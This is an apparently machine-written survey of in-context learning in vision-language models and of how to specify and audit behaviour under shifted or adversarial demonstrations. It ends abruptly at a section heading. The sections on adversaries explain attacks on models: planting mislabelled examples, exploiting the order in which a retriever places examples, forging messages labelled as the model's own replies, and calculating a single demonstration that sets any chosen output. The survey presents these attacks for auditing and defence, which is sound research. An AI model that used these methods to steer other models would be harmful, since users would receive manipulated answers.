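# Specifying and auditing what models learn from examples in the prompt, when the examples are shifted or adversarial

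## How a model learns a task from examples in its prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by worked examples in its prompt, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. For example, if a prompt lists five English words with their French translations and then a sixth English word without one, a capable language model continues with the French word. The examples don't carry over to the next user's prompt. Fine-tuning, the older way of adapting a model, changes the weights through further training, usually on thousands of labelled examples.

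A demonstration is an example in the prompt that pairs an input with its answer. The query is the final input, which the model must answer itself. Researchers count demonstrations in shots, so a 16-shot prompt has sixteen demonstrations and a zero-shot prompt has none.

The demonstrations in a prompt follow a hidden rule, a mapping from inputs to answers that the prompt does not state. A few demonstrations rarely identify a single task, because many different rules fit any short list of examples. Which rule the model applies to its next answer depends on its training as well as on the prompt. Whoever picks the demonstrations, carelessly or with bad intent, therefore has some influence over what the model does, and the extent of that influence has to be measured empirically.

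### From GPT-3 to prompts with images

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to wide attention with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 typically received ten to a hundred demonstrations, as many as would fit into a prompt of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% in the few-shot setting.

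"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether the model learned a new task from the demonstrations or recognised one it already knew from training. The paper suggested that the answer could vary by task. The model seemed to learn to unscramble words and use invented words from the prompt, whereas its ability to translate must have come from training, because a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach a language.

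A year later, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) added images to the prompt in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They kept the weights of a 7-billion-weight text model fixed and trained only a vision encoder, a network that converts a picture into the same kind of vectors that the text model uses for words. Each picture became two vectors, which the text model treated as two more entries in a sequence. Pictures and text could therefore follow each other in any order, even though training had used only single pictures with captions. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the system, called Frozen, scored 29.5% with no demonstrations, 35.7% with one and 38.2% with four. A control version trained on blacked-out pictures rose from 26.2% to 33.3% over the same range, so a large part of Frozen's gain may not come from the pictures.

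Flamingo, from the same company, DeepMind, was the first of these systems to do well by the standards of its day. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, trained it on text and pictures in their original order from some 43 million web pages, along with captioned images and videos. The largest version went from 56.3% on VQAv2 to 67.6% with 32 demonstrations. (Its "zero-shot" prompts did contain two examples, in text only, with the pictures left out.)

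### The parts of the prompt

Systems of this kind are vision-language models: they take images and text and produce text. A prompt in which images and text alternate, so that each image belongs to a piece of text, is an interleaved prompt. With k demonstrations it consists of k triples of image, question and answer, and then one more image and question whose answer is missing:

(I₁, Q₁, A₁), (I₂, Q₂, A₂), …, (Iₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ), (I, Q)

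Let D stand for the k triples. The model then amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers A, given the query and the demonstrations:

p(A | I, Q, D)

The user sees either the most probable answer or one drawn at random from this distribution. In-context learning occurs when D changes the distribution. Suppose that, for some picture, the model gives the answer "2" a probability of 0.9 when D is empty and 0.2 when D contains eight demonstrations. The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only D differs.

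The model produces its answer one token at a time, and in Flamingo's formulation the probability of each token depends on all the text and images that precede it. D is therefore a sequence, and reordering its triples may change the distribution.

Real prompts contain more than the triples. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, describe the input as a system prompt (standing instructions that set a persona or an output format), the demonstrations in a chosen order, an optional further instruction, and the query. Their description also covers the retriever, which picks the demonstrations from a larger pool, either at random or by similarity to the query. Prompt-based steering means directing a model's behaviour through instructions or demonstrations in the prompt.

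### What demonstrations can convey

Suppose each demonstration is a photograph of an animal with the question "how many legs?" and an answer. The demonstrations can convey the answer format, such as a bare digit instead of "The dog has four legs." They can also convey which known task the user has in mind. If the user drops the question and shows only photographs with the numbers 4, 2 and 4 beside them, the model has evidence that the task is to count legs rather than name species. Finally, the demonstrations can convey a new rule, such as writing the number of legs in an invented numeral system where "dax" is two and "blick" is four.

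Any of these can raise accuracy, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence of learning. Huang and colleagues suspect that format accounted for much of the gain in older open models. Their scoring required an exact match with a reference answer, and OpenFlamingo, an open counterpart of Flamingo, lost credit for a correct two-word answer when the reference had one word. Demonstrations from the same dataset show how long a reference answer usually is, so a model that learns only this will score higher without getting better at interpreting the pictures.

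Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced the terms task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. A model recognises a task when the demonstrations, even with wrong labels, are enough for it to identify the task and apply what it knows from training. It learns a task when it picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that was not in its training data. In their experiments on three families of text models, task recognition alone gave respectable accuracy but did not improve with model size or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared as model size increased, and it improved with more demonstrations.

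Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, prefer the terms skill recognition and skill learning, where a skill is a function that generates data. They count a model as learning a skill if it can fit data from a function that was absent from its training. This definition is cleaner, and it is usable for small models trained from scratch. But nobody outside the company can list what a commercial vision-language model was trained on, so in practice a "new" function is one that is unlikely to have been in the training data.

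Whichever model attempts them, tasks also differ in whether they are well defined without demonstrations, a distinction made by Huang and colleagues. When the task is to caption a picture or answer a factual question about it, the query alone determines the right answer. But a model needs solved examples to work out what an unknown arithmetic operator does or to name objects by made-up categories. *TwinICL* (2026) consists entirely of problems of this second kind. Each of its 38 rules turns an ordered row of shapes into a text answer, and it presents each problem once in text and once as an image.

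A model that scores well above chance must have used the demonstrations if the task has no definite answer without them. If the task is well defined without them, the model may be answering from the query alone. An evaluator can then tell whether the demonstrations affected its answers only by removing or altering them and comparing the results.

### Counting legs or recalling them

Suppose a prompt contains four demonstrations: a photograph of a dog labelled 4, a parrot labelled 2, a horse labelled 4 and an owl labelled 2. The hidden rule may be "count the visible legs" or "recognise the animal and recall its usual number of legs", since both produce these labels. Forty more ordinary animals would not help distinguish the rules, because both rules would give the same label for every one. In Bayesian terms, such demonstrations do not change the odds between the rules set by training. A photograph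 of a three-legged peacock would distinguish them, because counting gives 3 and recalling gives 2.

The example comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They use "training prior" to mean a regularity learned in training that favours one answer regardless of what the prompt shows, such as that birds have two legs. They call an image prior-consistent when it supports the favoured answer and prior-conflicting when it supports a different one. Correct answers on prior-consistent images alone cannot show that a model used the picture rather than the prior.

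Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) had earlier described a general form of this situation for text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Two rules, h₁ and h₂, both give the correct label for every demonstration but give different labels for every test item. The share of test items on which the model's answer matches h₁ measures its preference for h₁. In one prompt, they labelled positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or for subject. When they tested GPT-3 on items such as positive restaurant reviews, its answers strongly favoured sentiment.

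They also gave the same kind of prompt to two versions of GPT-3, and the results were more telling. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original version tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the version with additional training on instructions followed the meaning. The demonstrations were ambiguous in the same way for both, so the difference has to come from training.

With two possible labels, every answer that departs from one rule agrees with the other. Leg counts allow more than two answers. A model shown the peacock can answer 3, which matches the count, 2, which matches the usual number, or something else, such as 5, so an evaluator has to record a separate rate for each of the three cases.

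Including some altered animals in the demonstrations is not enough either. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made the first set of leg images for *Vision Language Models are Biased* by adding exactly one leg to each of 91 animals (23 birds and 68 mammals). Demonstrations drawn only from that set would rule out "recall the usual number", but they would fit "recall the usual number and add one" as well as they fit counting. Mixing ordinary and altered animals rules out both recall rules. Small details in the prompt's wording can also interfere. Both groups ask "How many legs does this animal have?" and request a number in curly brackets, but Vo and colleagues illustrate the format with a 9, which is wrong for every animal in their set, while Wang and colleagues use a 4, the usual answer for a mammal.

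### Two gaps

"Shifted" demonstrations can fail to fit in two ways. One is that the prompt is unlike anything the model saw in training. Flamingo is a mild case. It trained on sequences of at most five images, yet it benefited from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations. Alayrac and colleagues attribute this to a design in which each piece of text draws directly on the one image before it. A prompt can also differ from training in what its pictures show (five-legged dogs are rare on the web) or in the rule it demonstrates, as with the invented numerals.

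The gap can also lie between the demonstrations and the query. The demonstrations might show mammals when the query shows a bird, or be photographs when the query is a drawing. Their answers might all be 2 or 4 when the right answer is 3, or they might follow a different rule from the one the user wants. Huang and colleagues created such a gap on purpose by pairing queries from OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, with demonstrations from TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture. They regard this as the realistic case, because people with a new problem seldom have closely matching solved examples.

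These gaps can occur separately. A prompt with five-legged dogs in both the demonstrations and the query is far from anything in training, but if a model fails on it, a mismatch between demonstrations and query cannot be the reason. A prompt with sixteen ordinary dogs as demonstrations and an ordinary heron as the query is close to training, but the query differs from the demonstrations.

### What an adversary may control

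Shift can arise by accident, but an adversarial demonstration is one that somebody chose or altered to get a particular wrong or harmful output. How much an attacker can do depends on which parts of the prompt they control.

| Part of the prompt | A change to it in the leg-counting task |
|---|---|
| Image | Replace the ordinary dog with a five-legged one, or write a word into the picture |
| Text | Reword one question so that it asks about the species and not the picture |
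| Answer | Label a dog "6" |
| Order | Move a mislabelled dog to the last place before the query |
| Number | Add thirty more mislabelled dogs |
| Message role | Have the mislabelled examples arrive as the model's own earlier answers |

An adversary may control some aspects of an example but not others. Someone who uploads a picture to a shared collection controls the image and perhaps its caption, but not where it appears in a prompt. Retrieval weakens this separation. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) studied a common retriever that sorts demonstrations by similarity to the query and puts the most similar one last. It also found that models tended to copy the answer of the last demonstration. With such a retriever, an adversary who controls an example's content also has some control over its position.

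Images can also contain text, so someone who controls an image can sometimes control words in the prompt. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to their altered images (such as "Adidas" on a picture of a four-striped logo), counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points.

The last row of the table depends on how chat systems structure a prompt. They divide it into messages and mark each with a role: the developer's system message, the user's messages, the model's replies, and often the output of tools such as a web search. The same sixteen demonstrations can be quoted in one user message or presented as sixteen earlier exchanges in which the model seems to have given the answers. The second arrangement is called a continuation framing because it presents earlier text as behaviour for the model to continue rather than material to assess. An adversary who can write messages marked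 as the model's replies therefore has a different kind of access from one who can only add a document to the prompt.

This can all happen without a false label. An adversary who wants the model to report two legs for every bird could supply only correctly labeled photographs of ordinary birds, and a check of each demonstration would find no errors.

### Specification and audit

A behaviour specification is a testable statement of how a model's outputs may and may not vary with the demonstrations. For the leg-counting task it might read as follows, with figures that serve only as illustration:

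- If all legs are visible, the answer is the number of legs in the picture, whichever correctly labelled demonstrations come before it.
- The demonstrations may change the form of the answer (digit, word, brackets).
- Reordering the demonstrations changes the number in at most 1 query out of 100.
- One wrong label among sixteen changes it in at most 2 queries out of 100.
- Answers to questions on other subjects stay as they would be without the demonstrations.

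The last clause is meant to prevent broad misalignment, in which the model gives harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to the subject of the demonstrations. The first clause is a choice, and another user could reasonably make the opposite one. Someone building a quiz about species may show the model pictures of altered animals, give the usual number for the species as the answer, and want the model to do the same. No measurement can settle which choice is right, so the specification has to define when the demonstrations should override the picture or the model's habits.

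An audit checks a model against such a specification. The auditor builds prompts for each condition that the specification names, runs them, and reports which clauses hold and where they fail. A context draw is one sampled set of demonstrations, in a fixed order, used for many queries. Running a thousand queries with a single draw still tests only one set of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues prepared ten draws for every task, setting and number of shots.

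A single accuracy score can neither specify nor audit what a model learns from examples. It sets no requirement, and it depends on the mix of items in the test set. Vo and colleagues gave five leading models of 2025 a small set of unaltered pictures, without demonstrations, and all five got everything right. On animals with an added leg, their average accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals. With the same behaviour, such models would score about 95% on a test set of 95 ordinary animals and 5 altered ones, but about 51% on an evenly divided set. Across all seven subjects in the study, which ranged from flags to chessboards, 17.05% of answers about altered images were right and 75.70% matched the familiar answer. An accuracy score does not distinguish those familiar answers from other errors. Demonstrations can also improve accuracy on altered images while reducing it on ordinary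 ones. Wang and colleagues found that better counts on altered animals came with somewhat worse counts on ordinary animals, which a pooled score shows only as an overall improvement.

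## What theory and small trained models predict

A prompt can distinguish "count the visible legs" from "recall the usual number of legs" only if it includes animals with an unusual number of legs. A useful theory of in-context learning should predict how many of these animals it takes to change a model's answers, and how much damage a wrong label does. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a theory of this kind. It argues that in-context learning can emerge when training documents are coherent over long stretches, because a model then has to infer what a document is about to continue it. When the prompt is a list of worked examples, the model similarly infers what the examples have in common.

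### An average over candidate rules

Let h stand for a candidate rule. On the Bayesian account, the model's answer is an average over all the candidates:

p(A | I, Q, D) = Σₕ p(A | I, Q, h) · p(h | D)

Each rule makes its own prediction for the query, and p(h | D) is the weight of that prediction. The weight is the rule's posterior, meaning its probability in light of the demonstrations D. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, up to a constant that makes the weights add up to 1:

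p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(A₁ | I₁, Q₁, h) · … · p(Aₖ | Iₖ, Qₖ, h)

The factor p(h) is the rule's prior probability, which comes from training and applies before any demonstrations. Each other factor is the probability of one demonstrated answer if the rule is true.

Suppose training leaves only two candidate rules, "count" with a prior of 0.05 and "recall" with a prior of 0.95. A demonstration then shows a three-legged peacock labelled 3. This label has a probability of 0.9 under "count", which leaves some room for miscounting, and 0.1 under "recall", so the demonstration favours "count" by 9 to 1. The odds of "count" start at 1 to 19 and rise to 9 to 19 after one such demonstration, 81 to 19 after two, and 729 to 19 after three. The last column of the table applies the averaging formula to a new unusual animal.

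| Unusual animals shown | Posterior of "count" | Probability of answering with the visible number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

As the number of unusual animals increases, the posterior follows an S-shaped curve, a pattern researchers have since looked for in large models. Ordinary animals don't change the posterior, because both rules give their labels the same probability, so the factors cancel.

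The formula also shows how much a labelling error matters. A peacock with three visible legs and the label 2 favours "recall" by 9 to 1, so it cancels the evidence from exactly one correctly labelled unusual animal. After two correct demonstrations and one incorrect one, the posterior is 0.32. A rule with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero, whatever the prompt contains.

In theory, having many candidate rules need not add much error. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports an upper bound of log(N)/τ on the error due to the prompt, where N is the number of components in the mixture that the tasks come from and τ is the length of the prompt. Multiplying N by a thousand adds only about 7 to the numerator.

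The simple version of the account predicts that the order of the examples should not matter, because a product is the same in any order. But when Xie and colleagues trained small networks on GINC, an artificial dataset built to match their theory, the networks' accuracy varied with the order of the examples. In some cases the networks did better with no examples. The effect of order counts against the simple product, but not against Bayesian inference in general. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which each word depends on a hidden state that changes from step to step. Word order carries information in such text, so even a perfect Bayesian learner could be sensitive to it.

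A stricter test uses the martingale property. A Bayesian learner's current belief must equal the probability-weighted average of the beliefs it could hold after the next demonstration. For example, after one unusual animal, the posterior of "count" is 0.32. Suppose the next unusual animal can carry only its visible number or its usual number. With probability 0.36 it carries the visible number and the posterior rises to 0.81. With probability 0.64 it carries the usual number and the posterior falls back to 0.05, so the weighted average is still 0.32. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from Falck, Wang and Holmes that large language models violate this property on data whose order carries no information, and that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. It also cites a paper by Dalal and Misra that reaches the opposite conclusion, so the question is not settled for large models.

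### Small models trained on regression

Nobody can write down the prior of a large model. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on artificial regression problems. Here the hidden rule is a list w of 20 numbers. Each input x is also a list of 20 numbers, and its label is the dot product of the two:

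y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The prompt contains pairs of x and y but not w, which defines the rule relating them. Garg and colleagues drew x and w from a standard normal distribution and trained a model with 9.5 million parameters to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Training covered 32 million different rules.

The standard statistical method for comparison is least squares, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the demonstrations. Twenty demonstrations without noise determine all 20 numbers in w, so least squares makes no error from then on. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 has an error of 1.

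The model must compute its answer from the demonstrations by some general procedure, because looking up the most similar rule from its training would be less accurate. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training rules would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 rules, where the best match would give an error of about 0.5, and it did nearly as well as the original.

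They then changed the prompts without retraining the model. The table gives some of the errors with 40 demonstrations.

| Change to the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All demonstrations share one pattern of plus and minus signs, which the query almost never has | 0.004 |
| Rule w multiplied by 3 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs multiplied by 2 | 0.043 |
| Inputs divided by 3 | 0.30 |
| Inputs multiplied by 3 | 0.58 |

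The model predicted well when the changed signs made the demonstrations differ from the query, but its error rose nearly a thousandfold when rescaling the inputs made the whole prompt differ from the training data. Rescaling doesn't change w, and least squares would still recover it exactly from the 40 demonstrations, so the model fails even though the prompt contains all the information it needs.

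The model also did worse than least squares when inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. It performed about as well for the first ten demonstrations and then stopped improving. Its procedure evidently differs from least squares, though the two agree on prompts like those in training and on some others.

### When training covers only some of the rules

Garg and colleagues trained on rules pointing in every direction, whereas Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) withheld some directions in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. Each of their rules was a list of ten numbers whose squares sum to 1, so the rules formed the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They chose one direction as the pole and trained each model only on the cap of rules within an angle φ of it. They used twelve models, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested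 each one on rules at every angle from the pole.

Models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well on rules inside the cap and worse on rules outside it. Models trained on caps of about 120° or more did almost equally well everywhere, including on rules nearly opposite the pole.

This is a smaller extrapolation than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere's surface. But the share of the surface cannot be the whole explanation, because the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap contains only 75%. It also stayed there for models with two, three and ten layers. The threshold did change with the kind of task. It was about 135° with noisy labels or with yes-or-no labels, and somewhere between 60° and 135° when the rules were small neural networks, depending on how the experimenters sampled the networks.

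The number of rules matters as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on 4 to 2,048 distinct rules. Models trained on too few rules learned those rules but failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Models trained on many rules from a narrow cap handled new rules only inside the cap. To handle new rules outside the cap, a model needed to train on many rules from a wide cap.

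When the prompt held only a few demonstrations, the narrowly trained models beat least squares on rules from their own cap, since they could rely on what those rules had in common. An evaluator who tests such a model only on familiar rules will therefore see this advantage but not the model's weakness on other rules.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved a different condition. If every training label is a multiple of either the input's first number (y = a·x₁) or its second (y = b·x₂), but never a mixture, the trained model can still learn y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ from a long enough prompt. If training included only multiples of the first number, the model ignores the second, however many demonstrations it receives.

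In the general case, the rules come from a subspace, meaning everything one can build by scaling and adding r basic rules. The new rules come from another subspace at an angle θ to it, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. For a model trained on a single subspace, the expected squared error in very long prompts approaches

r·sin²θ + σ²

With r = 5 and no noise, this gives an error of 1.25 at an angle of 30° and the maximum error of 5 at a right angle.

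Now let training draw on two subspaces at right angles to each other, and let the new rules lie at any angle between them. The expected error is then below σ² + δ, for any chosen δ between 0 and r, if the training prompts have n demonstrations, the test prompt has at least as many, and

n > (2(r + σ²) + 1) · (r/δ − 1)

For r = 5, no noise and δ = 0.1, more than 539 demonstrations guarantee the result, but fewer may be enough.

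Both results are for a model with one layer of linear attention (a simplified form of the mechanism transformers use to combine parts of the prompt) and the best possible weights. They also assume normally distributed inputs and rules that lie exactly in the subspaces. In effect, the model estimates w and keeps only the part of that estimate that some combination of training rules could produce. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with a six-layer GPT-2-style model. They suggest that in many reported successes on "new" tasks, the new task is a combination of old ones.

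That explanation must be incomplete for larger transformers. Even a 15° cap contains enough different directions to build every rule on the sphere by scaling and adding. If that were enough, Goddard and colleagues' models would have succeeded with narrow caps, but they did not.

### Departures from Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian learner whose prior is the training distribution can never learn a rule outside the cap, because the rule starts with zero probability and no demonstration can raise it. The models trained on wide caps did learn such rules, so they are not Bayesian learners with that prior.

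The Bayesian account could still explain the findings if the models have a broader prior than their training data would suggest. Goddard and colleagues ask what prior would produce their results, but leave the question open. If theorists may choose the prior after seeing what the model does, however, the account no longer predicts behaviour from training data, which is what an evaluator wants it to do.

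Models can also do worse than a Bayesian learner. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict a label and the uncertainty of that prediction. On prompts like those in training, the transformers performed close to the best possible Bayesian predictor. The researchers then changed the label noise from a typical level of 1 to 0.5, 2 and 4. The Bayesian predictor started from the wrong prior, but more demonstrations corrected it. The transformers' predictions diverged from the Bayesian predictor's, and the gap grew with the size of the change in noise. The gap was smaller for a model trained on 65,536 tasks than for one trained on 4,096.

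Prompt length can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues trained models on prompts of at most 44 demonstrations and tested them on up to 100. A model with GPT-2's usual position markers got much worse beyond 44, while one without position markers stayed close to the Bayesian predictor. An evaluator who tested only prompts of up to 44 demonstrations would have no warning of this difference.

Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, found that large enough transformers imitated the Bayesian predictor wherever it could be calculated, but departed from it when they generalised to kinds of functions absent from training. A close match on familiar prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model will update in a Bayesian way on shifted ones.

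### How one demonstration can set the answer

So far the demonstrations have all been honest. Linear attention shows most clearly what a dishonest one can do, because its prediction is simple enough to write on one line:

ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

M is the number of demonstrations and x_q is the query. Each demonstration contributes its label times the dot product of its input and the query, which is large when the two point in a similar direction.

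Suppose M = 4, the terms of three demonstrations add up to 6, and the fourth demonstration has a dot product of 2 and a label of 1, so its term is 2. The prediction is (6 + 2)/4 = 2. For an adversary to make the model predict 10, the four terms must add up to 40, so the fourth must be 34. Since its dot product is 2, the adversary can do this by changing its label to 17.

Nothing is special about 10. If S is the sum of the other terms, the adversary needs the label

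y = (M · target − S) / (x·x_q)

and this has a solution for every target unless the dot product is exactly zero. The adversary could also leave the label at 1 and change the input until its dot product with the query is 34.

The example simplifies a theorem from *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024). In the theorem, a learned matrix stands between xᵢ and x_q. The adversary can replace any one demonstration in a prompt of any length and, with probability 1, obtain any chosen output. The adversary can use an ordinary input and calculate the label, or use any nonzero label and calculate the input, so either half of the replacement can look normal. The theorem holds at every point in training, for an idealised training process with particular starting weights.

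A longer prompt makes the change easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. If there are 40 demonstrations and the other 39 terms average 2, the adversary needs a term of 322, which takes a label of 161. A filter for extreme labels would be more likely to catch a label of 161 than one of 17.

The adversary in the theorem also knows the query, the other demonstrations and the model's weights, and uses all three in the calculation. Someone who plants a false example in a shared collection, without knowing which prompts will contain it, can still make answers less accurate but cannot set them to a chosen value this way.

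In the leg-counting calculation, one bad label could change the odds by at most a factor of 9, because the rules allowed for occasional errors. The linear-attention formula doesn't allow for errors, so a demonstration's influence grows in proportion to its label. Least squares has a similar weakness, as Anwar and colleagues point out. A procedure can therefore be accurate on clean data and still let one false example completely control its prediction.

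### Attacks on small transformers, and training against them

Anwar and colleagues next attacked GPT-2-style transformers, which have no such simple formula. They used regression problems with 20-number inputs and 40 demonstrations, and searched for harmful changes using the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the prompt affect the output. Changing the input of a single demonstration brought an eight-layer model's output very close to the chosen wrong answer. Attacks that changed only labels were harder and usually required changing several demonstrations. The theorem's claim about single labels therefore does not carry over directly to these models, at least under this search method.

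Models with more layers were not consistently better protected against altered demonstrations. Longer prompts helped when the number of altered demonstrations stayed the same, but not when the altered share stayed the same. A specification that permits one wrong label among 16 should therefore make clear whether it also permits 10 among 160.

Greater depth may protect a model against true but misleading examples and do little against arbitrary ones. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied misleading context that is factually correct. They placed the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" before a question about his best sport. Two copies made the 12-layer version of GPT-2 answer "basketball", while the 24-layer version took eight copies and the 36-layer version eleven. The larger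 versions also have wider layers, so this test alone cannot isolate the effect of depth. In a mathematical analysis of linear transformers, Li and colleagues also found that depth should help because extra layers allow smaller and more careful steps of learning from the context.

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to answer correctly on prompts altered by an attack, helped more reliably. Anwar and colleagues altered one or three demonstrations per prompt in training and tested the models with up to seven. Models trained against three altered demonstrations often resisted seven, especially when the attack changed inputs. Giving an ordinary trained model 100,000 additional steps of adversarial training worked about as well as 500,000 steps of adversarial training from scratch.

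The protection was strongest against the type of attack used in training. Training on altered labels gave only a modest defence against altered inputs, and vice versa. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean prompts, moderately for label attacks and very slightly for input attacks. To test a developer's claim of "adversarial training", an auditor therefore needs to know which part of the demonstration the training attacks changed and how many demonstrations they changed at once.

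### From one checkpoint to another

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights. Developers often have several checkpoints of nominally the same model, and auditing just one would save a lot of work if the results applied to the others.

Anwar and colleagues trained transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models performed about equally well on ordinary prompts. The researchers then took prompts that forced one model to give a chosen wrong answer and tried them on another. These attacks transferred quite well between models with three or six layers, but less and less well as the models became larger.

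Suppose an auditor has 100 adversarial prompts that work on checkpoint A, and only four of them work on checkpoint B. B may still be no safer than A, because the prompts were made for A, and another 100 made for B might succeed just as often. The auditor has to run a new search against B to find out. For the same reason, passing a fixed list of known attacks shows only that a checkpoint resists those attacks.

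Results on demonstrations that are shifted but not adversarial look more stable. When Goddard and colleagues repeated their experiment with new starting weights and new training rules, the results were consistent, including the change near 120°. In these small models at least, models from two training runs can have the same broad limits but fail on different altered prompts. An auditor might reasonably expect the effects of shift to carry over from one checkpoint to the next and confirm this with a small sample, but repeat the adversarial search in full.

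Neither experiment shows why the attacks fail to transfer. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn different algorithms from the same training, but they note that the models could also be implementing the same algorithm in different ways. They also didn't compare a model with a lightly updated version of itself, which is the more common case in practice. Attacks may or may not transfer better between two such versions, so the auditor still has to check.

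Attacks calculated from the linear-attention formula made the answers of GPT-2-style models worse but did not move them to the attacker's chosen value. Attacks designed for least squares had some success against some transformers, while attacks designed for transformers had less effect on least squares. This suggests that the transformers have weaknesses of their own, which studying the textbook method they appear to follow would not reveal.

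### What small models cannot show

Experiments with small models show that a transformer can learn a rule unlike any in its training, that it can match a Bayesian predictor on familiar prompts but depart from it on others, and that equally accurate models can have different weaknesses. These experiments cannot show how often any of this happens in a large pretrained model, and Garg and colleagues say that the extent of such learning in large language models is an open question.

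One obstacle to applying the threshold to large models is measuring how similar two tasks are. The angle between two lists of numbers is well defined, but nobody knows the angle between "count the visible legs" and "recall the usual number". Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure similarity for more general tasks. Without such a measure, an evaluator cannot tell whether a large model's training covered the equivalent of a 90° cap or a 150° one, and so cannot use the threshold to make a prediction.

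The small models are also trained on only one kind of problem. Every prompt a regression model saw in training was a regression problem, so it never has to distinguish demonstrations that set a task from ones that are quoted or meant to mislead it. A vision-language model also has to interpret the image, and it can use knowledge from training to answer the query without any demonstrations. It may also have been trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and its prompt may contain a system message that contradicts the demonstrations. Any of these could cause a wrong leg count, and regression experiments can't show which one did.

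The attacks also differ. An adversary can make a regression label arbitrarily large. In the leg-counting task, a label of 17 is a short piece of text, and no formula implies that it shifts the answer about four times as much as a label of 4. It may have less effect if the model treats it as an obvious mistake. Experiments on large models are needed to find out how they respond to wrong labels.

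## Tests in which only the demonstrations reveal the rule

In the regression experiments, the experimenter made up every rule and therefore knew the right answer to every query. An evaluator can do the same with a large pretrained model by choosing a rule, using it to generate the demonstrations and the query, and checking whether the model's answer exactly matches the rule's. The prompt never states the rule. For example, it might show sixteen rows of shapes, each followed by the name of its second shape, and then a seventeenth row with no answer.

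A model needs the demonstrations to succeed on these tests, and the evaluator can confirm this by running the same queries without them. If accuracy stays well above chance, something in the queries reveals the task.

### Why ordinary picture questions were a poor test

Early studies mostly measured in-context learning on image captions and questions about photographs. Huang and colleagues suspected that the demonstrations had mainly taught older models the answer format. Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) had already found evidence for this in *VL-ICL Bench*. They scored six models by exact match, then had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. With the second method, demonstrations brought almost no benefit. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, some models had only learned to reply "unanswerable" instead of "I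 don't know".

Zong and colleagues built ten tasks that depend more heavily on the demonstrations. In one, a demonstration shows "1 ? 3" with the answer 4, and the model has to work out that the question mark means addition. OpenAI's GPT-4V got 24% right without demonstrations and 92% with the best number of them. In another task, the demonstrations give invented names to two kinds of object. Every model scored zero without demonstrations, and the best reached 98.7% with them. Results on ordinary benchmarks predicted these scores poorly. LLaVA-Next-7B did well on those benchmarks without demonstrations but was among the weakest models on these tasks.

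Zhao, Dirac and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn from Visual Demonstrations of Ambiguous Spatial Reasoning?*, used an invisible line as the rule. The answer was YES if an object was on the correct side of the line and NO otherwise. The accompanying question could be as uninformative as "Is everything okay?" Guessing would score 50%, and with 1,000 test items a model needed more than 52.7% to do significantly better. On the tasks with one object and an uninformative question, only one of the five open models, MiniCPM-V-2.6, passed that threshold, scoring between 55.0% and 59.5%. LLaVA-Next scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, so its score doesn't show whether it had found the line. Fine-tuning on these tasks raised MiniCPM's average over all of them from 54.3% to 66.6%.

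### The same problem in text and in pictures

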